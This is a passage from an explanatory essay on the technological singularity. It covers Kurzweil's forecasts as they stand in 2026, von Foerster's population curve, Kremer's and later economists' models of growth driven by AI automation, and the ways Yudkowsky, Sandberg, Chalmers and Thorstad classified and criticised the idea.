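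Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be much simpler than its finished structure, because the genome has to contain the instructions for building it. In 2002 he had told More that the genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information after compression, and that about half of it concerns the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so each of those brain-related bytes would have to account for roughly nine million of them. The genome therefore cannot specify every connection, and much of the brain must come from repeated patterns.

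The reply weakens the argument from variety, but a short set of genetic instructions can still be hard to understand. Their effect depends on the cells that carry them out, and the brain then changes through years of experience that the genome does not record. Engineers who knew only the genome would still have to learn how it produces an adult who can design a chip.

Researchers did not produce the brain models Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. AI still advanced quickly because engineers trained neural networks on human writing and other data instead of waiting to understand the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would advance slowly, but AI needed much less neuroscience than their argument or Kurzweil's main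 plan suggested. Kurzweil had told More that reverse engineering the brain was not the only possible route.

### The predictions in 2026

*Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that, by Kurzweil's own count, 86 per cent of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate. The predictions most relevant to the merger have had mixed results.

| Prediction | Made in | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 | 2005 | Right, about a year late |
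| Computers read and model what they have read by the 2010s | 2001 | Largely right, but a few years early |
| $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain by 2020 | 2005 | Missed |
| Researchers have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | 2005 | Missed |
| Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases by about 2020 | 2005 | Missed |
| Cheap table-top machines make almost anything in the 2020s | 2005 | No sign of it |
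| AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2029 | 1999 | Open |
| People connect the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s | 2024 | Open |

By Kurzweil's own figures, hardware had not reached his price target by 2023. The curve in his 2001 essay gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005. An 11,200-fold improvement raises that to roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ by 2023, about one-twentieth of the target.

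The 2029 prediction has held up much better. In a Turing test, judges hold text conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029 under rules stricter than most. Language models have already passed short versions of the test, but those do not decide the bet. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus had come to agree with his date. By July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

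If Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is roughly right, machines at or above the human level would exist for at least some years before people could merge with them. Present brain implants are nowhere near the connection he describes, and he expects superhuman AI to help engineers build it. In the meantime, machines could already be designing better machines, so people would be joining a process that machines had begun to drive.

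## Population growth as the engine, and machines as its replacement

Kurzweil dated the singularity by extrapolating the price of computing, but in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had extrapolated world population to find a date. In their *Science* paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", they fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years. The curve becomes infinite on the date in the title, which has now passed.

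Economists later explained the curve by a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas and better ideas support more people. Falling birth rates broke that loop in the twentieth century. Some economists think artificial workers could restore it.

### The forecast for 2026

If *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year, the fitted formula is:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

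The exponent is almost exactly 1, so the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. This is called hyperbolic growth. The doublings come faster and faster, unlike in exponential growth, and the formula gives an infinite population on a definite date.

The table compares the formula with population estimates. Michael Kremer's economics paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) used the estimates up to 1990 to test his own model, and the later ones are from the United Nations.

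| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For about thirty years the forecast was slightly too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the turning point to around 1993, when growth began to fall behind the forecast. By 2025 the formula gave almost twelve times the actual population.

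The curve also fits the distant past less well than first reported. The reported typical error of about 7 per cent depended on the choice of population estimates, and on Kremer's figures the formula is more than 40 per cent too low for the year 1. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. He found a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000, which, if extended, implies an infinite population in 2030, but much slower growth before 1700. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

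Von Foerster probably did not mean the date literally, since it was his birthday and the fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that an early version had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors changed to the funnier "be squeezed". MacEachern reads the paper as a serious piece of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On this reading, famine and disease would not stop population growth because people could cooperate to overcome them, so people would have to limit it on purpose.

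### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors explained the acceleration only loosely, suggesting that a larger population might cope better with its environment because people communicate and form coalitions. Kremer replaced this explanation with two assumptions about technology.

The first is that inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. If everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them all. Let *A* be the level of technology, *P* the population and *g* the inventiveness of an average person:

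(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *gP*

The second comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. The amount of land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less to output than the one before. Kremer writes output as *AP*ᵅ, with α less than 1, which makes income per person *A*/*P*¹⁻ᵅ. When technology improves, income rises and the population grows until income falls back to the level at which births just replace deaths. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people. More generally, the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

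Putting the two together gives:

(1/*P*) d*P*/d*t* = *kP*, or d*P*/d*t* = *kP*²

Here *k* is *g*/(1 − α). The percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so doubling the population doubles the rate. The solution is 1/*P* = 1/*P*₀ − *kt*, where *P*₀ is the starting population. The right-hand side reaches zero after 1/(*kP*₀) years, when the population becomes infinite.

In Kremer's data, which begin a million years ago, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth. At that rate, a population of one billion would double in 95 years, then again in 48 and again in 24. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 191 years, just as Yudkowsky's ever faster researchers finished after four years. Starting from the 3.02 billion people alive in 1960, the population would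 become infinite in 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

Population size explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. Both figures are high for data of this kind. But population and its growth rate both rose through most of history, so a third factor might have driven both.

Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people mean more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500. The Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. If land area had made no difference, the chance of this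 exact order would have been 1 in 120.

The order of the regions supports Kremer's mechanism, but there are only five, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model fits their population densities less well than their order. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate he was using.

### How the loop broke

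The simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once, which becomes impossible as population rises. A population of 16 billion would have to grow by 8.4 per cent a year, faster than people can reproduce. Even if everyone had wanted as many children as possible, technology would eventually have grown faster than population, and incomes would have risen.

In Kremer's fuller model, higher incomes at first speed up population growth because fewer people die, but beyond a certain level they slow it. Parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, and women's earnings matter especially. Families also invest more in each child's education. So the technology that the growing population produced eventually made people rich enough to choose smaller families.

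The world's population is no longer doubling faster each time. It took about 125 years to go from one billion to two, about 45 to reach four, and 48 to reach eight in 2022. Under Kremer's equation, the last doubling should have taken 24 years. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster had called for a deliberate "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady. Some governments did intervene, but most of the decline in the birth rate came from the choices of individual families.

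SSC Podcast (2019) describes this history as a cancelled singularity and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall says that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he treated a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. The same warning applies to Yakovenko, whose new curve has the population peaking at about 8.2 billion in 2030, whereas United Nations projections have it growing until the 2080s and passing ten billion.

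People still have ideas that raise output, but the extra output now raises incomes instead of population. This matters for any human-driven account that relies on the number of people. Kremer considered a version of his model, proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which each percentage gain in technology takes more work than the last. There, technology can keep improving at a steady rate only if the number of people looking for ideas keeps growing. When the population levels off, countries can move more people into research for a time, but progress eventually slows.

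### Workers that output can buy

Machines could make the labour force grow with the economy again, as population once did. As Hanson had suggested to the extropians, adding workers would no longer require waiting for people to grow up. More workers would produce more output, and some of that output would pay for more workers.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson put the idea into a standard growth model. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs they are best at. Wages rise because the machines make people's remaining work more valuable. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson calls the result an "intelligence population explosion".

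With his estimates, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence and by about 40 per cent after it. Output would then double about every two years instead of every sixteen. This requires machines that can do most jobs and computing that keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate. Growth is much faster but still exponential, so output never becomes infinite.

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020) surveys many models of this kind, with results ranging from a modest speed-up in growth to infinite output in finite time. Much of the difference comes from how much of the work machines can do in each model and whether that work includes research.

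*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, begins with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In this model, income per person grows at *g*/(1 − α), where *g* is the rate at which technology improves and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines. Automation moves work from people to machines and so raises α. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, income grows by 1.5 per cent when capital's share is a third, but by 10 per cent when it is nine-tenths. But people have been automating work since the Industrial Revolution, while growth rates and capital's share have stayed fairly steady, so any model in which automation speeds up growth has to explain why it has not already done so.

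A runaway is easier to get if machines do everything. Suppose capital *K* produces output *AK* without any human labour, and the economy reinvests a share *s* of it:

d*K*/d*t* = *sAK*

If human researchers keep improving *A* at a steady rate, growth gets faster every year, but output is finite on every date. If machines also do the research, so that d*A*/d*t* = *bK*, where *b* is a constant, then *K* ends up roughly proportional to *A*² and technology follows:

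d*A*/d*t* ≈ (*s*/2)*A*²

This is Kremer's equation with technology in place of people, and its solution reaches infinity in finite time. Automating production alone makes growth accelerate, while automating research as well can, in theory, produce a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

The last equation assumes that each new idea takes the same effort as the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask what happens if ideas get harder to find. They use an estimate that, in the American economy, doubling research investment eventually multiplies productivity by only about 2⁰·³², an increase of 25 per cent. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when capital, including any machines that do people's jobs, rises by 1 per cent. Growth is hyperbolic if β + 0.32 exceeds 1.

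If people do all the labour, β is roughly 0.3. Doubling capital and research investment then multiplies output by 2⁰·⁶², or about 1.5, so each round of reinvestment yields less than the last. If machines can do all the labour, β is close to 1 and the same doubling multiplies output by about 2.5. The feedback therefore continues even when research gets much harder, as long as investment can also increase the supply of labour.

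Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate when growth would become explosive without any improvement in technology. They define growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent in a year. If the economy reinvests 20 per cent of its output, it reaches that rate when the computing and electricity for one artificial worker cost no more than about $15,000. Their rough estimate of the actual cost, based on 2023 hardware and a guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, is also about $15,000.

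The estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, so small errors matter. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, the economy would have to reinvest everything it produces. If hardware becomes ten times cheaper, which would take less than four and a half years at Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time, reinvesting 4 per cent would be enough. The calculation also assumes that software is as efficient as the brain.

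A machine loop depends on reinvestment, so it could break much as the population loop did when people became richer and had fewer children than they could afford. The owners of an automated economy might prefer to consume more and buy fewer machines, or governments might restrict the machines' use. Erdil and Besiroglu mention both possibilities, though they think restrictions would need lasting cooperation between countries. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

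### Dates from economic history

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses the historical record instead of assumptions about machines. Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and its median path becomes infinite in 2047. He took this as a sign that the present steady growth may be less stable than it looks, though he did not expect output to become infinite.

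Like von Foerster's forecast, this one extends a pattern that was already failing. Growth in recent decades was slower than Roodman expected from his model, which is what Kremer's account predicts once birth rates fall. Extending the curve to 2047 assumes that something will take over the role of population growth. AI could do so, but the historical data contain no evidence that it will.

The data also fit a different pattern. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as a combination of three periods of exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate was constant within each period but much higher than in the one before. On this reading, machine intelligence could begin a fourth period, and extrapolating from the earlier ones would not predict infinite output. Estimates for ancient economies are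 too rough to settle which description is better.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

Machines could meet Erdil and Besiroglu's condition without doing all the work. If labour accounts for 70 per cent of production, machines would need to take over only a little more than half of labour's part to raise β from 0.3 to 0.68. This assumes that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, but a hospital with unlimited diagnoses and no one to operate could not treat many more patients.

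This is the economists' version of the limit that the remaining human step put on Engelbart's researcher. They often connect it with William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet still needs as many players as in Beethoven's time. When machines make most things cheap, the work they cannot do takes up a growing share of spending and limits overall economic growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* uses this effect to explain how automation could continue for two centuries without faster growth. It also shows that growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly everything.

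Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) quantified the objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They used the record of American automation to set up a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates only slowly in the model because of "weak links", essential tasks that still depend on people, whose productivity improves slowly. Output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060.

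How tightly these tasks limit the economy depends on what happens to the people machines replace. The table shows the highest output the economy could reach, relative to its level before automation, if machines supplied some tasks in unlimited quantities and everyone moved to the remaining tasks. In the middle column, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. In the last column, tasks can replace one another, but only to a limited extent (an elasticity of substitution of one half).

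| Share of tasks automated | Fixed proportions | Limited substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Every figure in the table is finite, so weak links rule out a true singularity while any essential human task remains, but they still allow a period of explosive growth. At 30 per cent a year, an economy takes almost nine years to become ten times larger, and more than seventeen to become a hundred times larger. The table is optimistic, since it assumes that displaced accountants can become surgeons and that energy and raw materials never run short. But it shows that people could remain essential to the economy during an enormous expansion.

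The speed of automation then matters more than the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration depends on machines taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. Earlier machines usually needed a separate invention for each kind of work, but a general AI system might learn many kinds at once, which would make the historical pace a poor guide. Measurements inside AI companies could show whether this is happening in research.

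In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) goes further by assuming that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing power expands, automating all bottleneck work becomes worthwhile, though people may keep some supplementary jobs. Output then grows in line with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

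This answers the objection only if Restrepo's starting assumption is right, since Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that machines have not yet taken over. Even so, it shows that a list of jobs people will always keep does not prove that growth must be slow. If machines could do everything except act in live theatre, the economy could grow very quickly while theatre tickets became expensive, but if the exception were repairing power stations, the economy would soon run short of electricity.

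## How scholars classified and explained the accounts

From 2007 onwards, several writers tried to classify the different meanings of the singularity. Most grouped them by what would happen, such as a runaway process or an unpredictable future, and paid less attention to who would cause it. As a result, many readers now remember Vinge's 1993 essay as being about AI or unpredictability, although its four routes to the singularity include computers, improved people and combinations of the two.

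### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky divided singularity discussions into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | The curves are smooth enough to date future inventions | Kurzweil |
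| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will differ in kind | Nobody can predict anything after that | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to increase it further | The loop runs away to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims support each other but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that the future after that arrival is unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that progress would by then run at the speed of transistors.

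He compared the runaway to nuclear fission. For a runaway to occur, each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.99, one improvement leads to about 100 in all before the process dies out. At 1.01, the process can continue until it reaches some physical limit.

The loop does not require artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky illustrated it with people who use brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces. His schools therefore do not match the division between machine-driven and human-driven accounts. An author can also belong to more than one school. Vinge's essay, for example, also predicted that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones in less and less time, which is the Intelligence Explosion claim. By 1998, Vinge was less sure that superhumans would be unknowable.

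Yudkowsky probably placed Vinge in the Event Horizon school because Good had already described the loop, so unpredictability looked like Vinge's own contribution. Vinge's essay, also circulated online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, defines the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, later repeated the three schools with one name in brackets after each, without mentioning Vinge's four routes.

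### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to a new form of organisation
- a crisis caused by growing complexity
- the point at which growth begins to slow
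- infinite progress, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible

He listed Vinge under the prediction horizon definition, although he noted that the 1993 essay uses "singularity" in several senses. Later in the paper, he called Vinge's argument a restatement of Good's and wrote that AI, intelligence amplification or distributed intelligence could each produce the intelligence explosion. He left the human-driven routes out of his list of definitions but included them when he discussed how the process would work.

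His discussion of models also makes it clear why the driver matters. One model comes from Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose hardware estimates Vinge had used. Let *X* be the world's knowledge, and suppose that computing power is *e*ˣ. If a fixed number of people produce all new knowledge without help from computers, knowledge grows at a steady rate:

d*X*/d*t* = 1

Computing power then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge, the equation becomes

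d*X*/d*t* = *e*ˣ

and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. If people and computers both contribute, the rate is 1 + *e*ˣ. Growth then looks like Moore's law for a long time but still ends in a singularity.

Moravec decided that *e*ˣ was far too optimistic. Adding the two terms also assumes that computers' work can replace people's, so that no human step limits the pace.

Solomonoff, who had described the speed explosion in 1985, modelled a community of computer scientists that grows only by adding AI, while the number of people stays constant. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and the doubling time shrinks as the community grows. If a year's spending on AI initially buys as much ability as the whole human community has, the community's ability becomes infinite in the model after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes about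 21 years, less than five times as long.

These models calculate what follows from the assumption that machines can do the researchers' work, but they don't explain how a mind would find improvements to itself. Sandberg concluded that there was "a notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion, a remark Yudkowsky later quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Sandberg also pointed out that historical data probably cannot confirm or refute such an explosion, since fitting a curve to the past assumes the process is already under way.

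### Where Chalmers and the 2012 volume drew the line

Chalmers defines "AI+" as an artificial system more intelligent than any present human, and he counts people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial. A chip designer with a sufficiently good implant would be an AI+. The definition covers Vinge's computers and interfaces, and probably his networks of people and machines. The only route it clearly excludes is purely biological improvement.

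Chalmers concentrated on machines because he expected the speed and structure of biological brains to limit enhanced people, so that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage". But this is a prediction about which route will go further, and his definition makes it easy to forget that people could begin the process.

Chalmers returned to the distinction when he discussed values. "Human-based AI" comes from enhancing people or emulating their brains, and "non-human-based AI" comes from designing something new. Human-based systems would probably start with the values of the people they came from, which are imperfect but familiar. So for Chalmers, whether the process starts from a person matters mostly because it affects what the resulting systems aim for.

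*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a volume of essays and replies, came closest to separating machine-driven from human-driven accounts. In one of its two scenarios, software minds improve themselves until they surpass people. In the other, people amplify their own abilities and become "posthuman", overcoming ageing and disease as well as mental limits. Nine chapters deal with artificial superintelligence and four with posthumans.

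The editors cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the software scenario, although at least two of the routes it describes belong in the posthuman scenario. They also count brain emulations as posthumans, whereas Chalmers treats emulation as a way of building AI. The editors would therefore classify Hanson's emulated engineer as a posthuman, while Chalmers would classify it as a machine.

| | Sorts accounts by | Where Vinge's essay goes | What happens to its human routes |
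|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The claim about the future | Event Horizon | Part of the core claim, but lost when others repeat only the label |
| Sandberg | Meaning, then growth model | Prediction horizon, then a model of self-improvement | Missing from the meaning, present in the model |
| Chalmers | Level of intelligence | A forecast of greater-than-human intelligence | Mostly count as artificial |
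| Eden and colleagues | The kind of being that results | Artificial superintelligence | Have their own scenario, without Vinge |

Vinge was partly responsible for writers dropping the human routes, because he sometimes described his own claim as one about machines. Not everyone dropped them. Penguin Random House describes Murray Shanahan's book on the singularity as covering AI, "cognitively enhanced biological intelligence, or both".

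### Chalmers's argument

Good had moved from "machines can design machines" to an explosion in a single sentence. Chalmers divided the argument into premises, so that a critic would have to say which one is wrong:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be superintelligence, which he calls "AI++".

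He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises include the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

Chalmers gave two main arguments that human-level AI is possible. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

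The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarked, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Likewise, a more accurate brain emulation is only a better copy of the same brain. A learning algorithm can be extended, because engineers can improve it or train it for longer. Chalmers thought AI would either come from an extendible method like this or help people find one.

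The step from AI+ to superintelligence rests on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

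The thesis concerns the size of each step, not the time it takes, and time was Hanson's worry about the engineer who keeps redesigning itself. To argue for "soon" rather than just "eventually", Chalmers added that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

He also showed that the argument needs some ability that helps to create more of itself, plausibly programming, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities grow only if they are connected with that ability, so a program could become far better at writing programs without becoming much better at making peace.

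Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, since another country might then build it first.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his working paper (Thorstad 2022) but "undersupported" in the published version, a weaker charge that fits his arguments better.

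Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers offered little. Chalmers had suggested that a small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, which the next step of the loop would require.

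Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. He attributes this to the problems rather than the people working on them, so the same difficulty would slow enhanced researchers as well as machines.

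Thorstad uses the same figures against a model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model works only if improvement gets easier as the system becomes more intelligent. Bostrom based this on Moore's law, assuming that chips had kept doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold.

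His other objections concern bottlenecks like the one Engelbart's researcher faced, physical limits, and the gap between computing power and ability. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

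Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind, but he said the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He added that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

The chip figures also provide a better answer to Thorstad's point about harder ideas than the Turing example does. Chips doubled about 21 times while the research effort needed to keep them doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling raised the required effort by only about 14 per cent. If programs did the research, twice as much computing power could run twice as many of them. Effort would then grow much faster than difficulty, and each doubling would come sooner than the last. This argument assumes that twice as many programs do twice as much useful research, and that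 experiments and factories keep up, so it does not answer Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

Whether the gains in chess are linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as many game points. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers admitted a similar problem in his own argument, which might succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on its logarithm. The loop depends on ability at AI research, and neither of them had a direct measure of that.

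Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis was a guess, but a lack of support for it is not evidence that it is false. He also leaves aside weaker claims about faster economic growth, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

### Why people find the idea attractive

Other scholars have asked why people believe in a singularity. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, reviewed the 2012 volume on its blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and found the arguments "less interesting than the fact that many serious people" cared about the topic.

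An explanation of why people believe something cannot refute a calculation, which is right or wrong regardless of who does it. Such an explanation matters more when the evidence is someone's judgement, because people who badly want an outcome may overestimate its chances. Yudkowsky's 1998 estimate of how soon he could build a superhuman intelligence was a judgement of this kind.

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, criticised what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of ideas in which people are essentially computers and better hardware will inevitably produce minds that surpass them. He argued mostly from his experience of software, which he thought remained fragile and wasteful however fast the hardware became. He also thought that a machine could pass the Turing test because the judge had lowered her standards. This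 helps to explain why people credit machines with human work, since a program looks more independent to someone who overlooks its programmers.

Kurzweil replied that software was improving too, citing speech-recognition programs that had become better and cheaper. The success of neural networks has since weakened Lanier's argument about fragile code. Lanier's point about credit is harder to dismiss, because language models learn from text that people wrote. But that point concerns where the machines' abilities came from, and machines that learned everything from people might still design better machines.

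The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He concluded that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their claims from those traditions, according to his and Robinson's introduction to a journal issue. In both the books and the religious writings, a flawed world gives way to a perfect one, and people leave their mortal bodies for better ones. God guarantees this outcome in the religious writings, while evolution and technology guarantee it in Kurzweil's account. Machine-driven accounts may appeal to people partly because an outcome that doesn't depend on human effort can feel more certain.

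The forecasts resemble prophecies more in structure than in content. Geraci and Robinson also cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who found that the promises of digital immortality conflict with most Christian ideas of transcendence. A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. A doctor who tells a patient that his pain will end and he will walk again is also promising deliverance, but the patient should judge that promise by the medical evidence.

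In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky had dismissed the "geek religion" reading as coming from people who had not understood any of the three schools. In the 2012 volume, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning based on faith, and the editors printed replies by Vinge and Michael Anissimov. The sociologist Ted Goertzel, reviewing the volume on its blog, answered that the sceptics were more fideistic, because they attacked a claim of certainty that nobody in the book had made. Goertzel was not a neutral reader, because his son Ben had co-written a chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable. But he conceded that the sceptics were most convincing when they questioned predictions of timing, especially Kurzweil's.

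The anthropologist Abou Farman spent time with Americans who hope to avoid death, including members of cryonics organisations, and described them in *On Not Dying* (2020). He argued that their hopes come largely from secular science and are not just religion in disguise. If a mind is a pattern of information and there is no afterlife, death becomes an urgent technical problem. This suggests a practical reason to prefer a machine-driven singularity. A 60-year-old who wants to live indefinitely cannot wait for several generations of slightly better human researchers, and someone who is frozen needs a future civilisation that can revive her.

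Farman's fieldwork is better evidence about believers' motives than a comparison of texts, because he could ask believers directly. But people who pay to have their bodies frozen are an unusual group. Good and Hanson also argued from machine design and economics, so their arguments do not depend on anyone's wish to live forever.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a political explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres used published writings and links between people and organisations to trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that these ideas led wealthy donors and AI companies to pursue general AI when they could have built systems for well-defined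 purposes.

James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, had already objected that the label lumps together people with very different politics. The people it covers also disagree about the singularity, as More, Hanson and Yudkowsky did on the extropians' list. Eugenics was a programme for changing people, so its influence would explain an interest in human enhancement more directly than a preference for machines.

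The evidence about money is more persuasive. Thorstad, who does not use the acronym, also writes that the singularity hypothesis helped to shift donations within effective altruism from global health towards preventing catastrophes, including one caused by self-improving AI. This explanation bears on the forecast itself, because people who expect machines to drive progress may fund the laboratories that build them. That funding is likely to bring human-level AI sooner, though it doesn't make each later improvement easier to find.

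## Society as the thing that improves itself

Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers wrote mainly about minds that make better minds. Other writers think no single mind, human or artificial, has ever driven progress for long. They credit whole societies, in which people use institutions, books and machines to produce better institutions, books and machines. Kremer's loop is one version of this idea, with population size as the main cause. Francis Heylighen, Cosma Shalizi, François Chollet and Ted Chiang focus more on how people and their tools are connected.

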